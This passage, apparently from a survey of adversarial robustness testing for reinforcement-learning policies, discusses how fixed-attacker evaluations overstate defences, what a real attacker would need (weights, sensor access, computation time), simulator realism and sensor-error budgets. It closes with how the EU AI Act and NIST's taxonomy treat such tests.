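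Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any one fixed attack takes little effort. An evaluation that reuses an old attacker can therefore make a defence look far better than it is. After KataGo's developer added the ring positions, the original attacker won none of its games, so a tester who used only that attacker would have reported complete success.

Retraining ended better for ANYmal than for KataGo, since the last attackers against the robot failed. One likely reason is that those attackers could choose only a few numbers within narrow limits, while a Go opponent can steer the game into a huge variety of positions. The two groups also used different amounts of training, so their results do not show that walking is easier to defend than Go.

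The attacker doesn't even have to be an opponent. In *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Peng, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained bystanders that take no direct part in the victim's task and affect it only through their shared surroundings. They report that the bystanders reduced win rates by 87 to 96 per cent on four maps of the strategy game StarCraft II, by 80 per cent in a highway simulation and by 40 per cent at a simulated intersection. In traffic, such a bystander could be another car that never tampers with the victim's sensors.

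### What a real attacker would need

A white-box PGD test gives the attacker several advantages that an outsider may not have. This is reasonable for a test meant to find the worst case, but estimating how likely an attack is requires considering each advantage separately.

#### The policy's weights

To run a gradient attack, an outsider would have to steal the policy's weights, find them published or train a substitute. Keeping the weights secret offers limited protection, however, because KataGo's attackers only needed to be able to run its network, and Korkmaz's image changes didn't require even that.

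#### Control over the sensor data

PGD reads the true sensor values and changes them before they reach the policy. On a robot, this would usually mean breaking into its software. For this reason, Peng and colleagues consider it impractical to assume that an attacker has full control of a victim's surroundings.

Someone with that much access would also have little reason to keep changes within one brightness level. They could replay an old image or, with slightly more access, send commands straight to the motors. A small budget makes sense for studying the network or modeling an attacker who has to avoid detection, but it doesn't cover everything an intruder could do.

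#### Time within one control cycle

A simulator can wait while the attacker computes, but a robot cannot. If one gradient takes time g, the policy takes time p to choose an action, and the control cycle lasts T, then an attack with K gradient steps on the current observation must satisfy

K · g + p ≤ T

The ANYmal policies of Shi and colleagues act every 20 milliseconds. If p is 0.5 milliseconds, ten-step PGD must compute each gradient in under 1.95 milliseconds, and fifty-step PGD in under 0.39. The simulation of Zhang, Duan and colleagues has a 10-millisecond cycle, so the limits there are 0.95 and 0.19 milliseconds. A small network on a fast processor might meet these limits, but a large network that processes camera images may not.

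The time limit rules out some attacks but doesn't make the policy safe. A learned adversary needs only one pass through its network at each time step, and a permanent tilt of the camera needs no computation. Sun and colleagues chose a type of diffusion model that needs fewer denoising steps so that SHIFT could run in real time.

#### A simulator that matches the world

An attacked reward, like a certificate, is only as accurate as the simulator used to compute it. The ANYmal trials are encouraging because the attack failed at 2 degrees and succeeded at 3 both in the simulator and on the robot. Few robustness tests check simulated results against a real system.

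Work on cybersecurity gives an idea of how common unrealistic simulators are. In *SoK*, McFadden, Foley and colleagues (2026) reviewed 66 papers that apply deep reinforcement learning to tasks such as defending networks and finding software flaws. They judged that 18.2 per cent used contrived or oversimplified environments and that another 22.7 per cent did so in part. The review excluded research on attacking reinforcement learning policies, so these shares do not describe the robustness literature.

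Testing a program under simplified conditions can hide its weaknesses. In experiments, a program that searches websites for places where an attacker could slip commands into a database found 88.5 per cent of the flaws on test sites that do not filter their input, but only 41.1 per cent on sites that do.

In another experiment, policies defended a simulated network of 13 computers, with zero as the best possible score. They averaged −17.2 when the defender moved before the attacker at each time step, as in training. When the attacker moved first, the average fell to −72.7, even though nobody had altered the observations or improved the attacker. A policy could pass a PGD test in this simulator and still fail against real intruders, because they don't follow a fixed turn order.

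### When the test also covers sensor errors

These objections concern attackers, but a worst-case test need not assume one. If no perturbation in B(s) can reduce the reward below 600 points, neither can a faulty sensor whose errors stay within B(s). On this view, the attack is only a method of searching for harmful errors, so it does not matter whether a real attacker could obtain the weights or compute gradients in time.

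The argument is sound under three conditions. The sensor's errors must stay within the budget in the tested norm at every time step. They must affect only what the policy observes, unlike a push or a worn motor. The 600 points must come from a certificate. If 600 is only the reward under PGD, a sensor could in principle produce a harmful error that PGD missed, although a random error is unlikely to match a rare harmful pattern.

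Meeting the first condition takes a large budget because each episode contains many readings. An episode of 400 time steps with 34 measurements per step has 13,600. Suppose their errors are independent and normally distributed. If the tester sets ε to three standard deviations, about 0.27 per cent of the readings, or roughly 37 per episode, will fall outside the budget. For 95 per cent of episodes to stay entirely within it, ε has to be about 4.6 standard deviations.

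Shi and colleagues compared the ANYmal robot's own estimate of its orientation with a motion-capture system and found errors of up to almost 3 degrees on flat indoor ground. This measurement shows that an attack limited to 3 degrees is realistic in size there. They note that errors grow considerably on rough or slippery ground, so a policy that is safe at 3 degrees may not be safe outdoors.

A failed test is harder to translate into a risk. The attack at 3 degrees also set the commands and timed every error to suit the robot's movements, and orientation errors alone did not topple the robot. The result proves that a harmful combination of realistic size exists, but doesn't show how often one would occur by accident. To estimate that, a tester would have to replay recorded sensor errors and count the falls.

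Some sensor faults that seem small lie far outside the usual budgets. A loose bracket that tilts a camera by 1.4 degrees is an ordinary fault, but a rotation of that size left almost no reward on BankHeist.

### The EU AI Act and NIST's taxonomy

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act (2024) requires systems that the Act classes as high-risk to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. They must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults in the system or its surroundings, including those that arise from interaction with people or other systems. They must also resist attempts by unauthorised parties to exploit their weaknesses. Where appropriate, developers must take measures against inputs designed to make a model err, such as the perturbations in a PGD test.

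The article does not specify a norm, a budget, a number of gradient steps or a reward that a policy must retain. It leaves measurement methods to later work, which the European Commission is to encourage. A developer could offer a PGD result as evidence that a policy resists manipulated inputs, but the result would be little evidence of how the policy handles faults such as a tilted camera or trouble caused by other road users.

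The 2025 edition of *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is voluntary guidance and sets no pass mark. It classifies attacks by the stage at which they occur and by the attacker's goals, abilities and knowledge. In its terms, PGD on a trained policy is a white-box evasion attack. Readers of a test report that used this term would know that the attacker knew the weights and could change the policy's inputs, but they would still need the budget and attack settings to interpret the reward.
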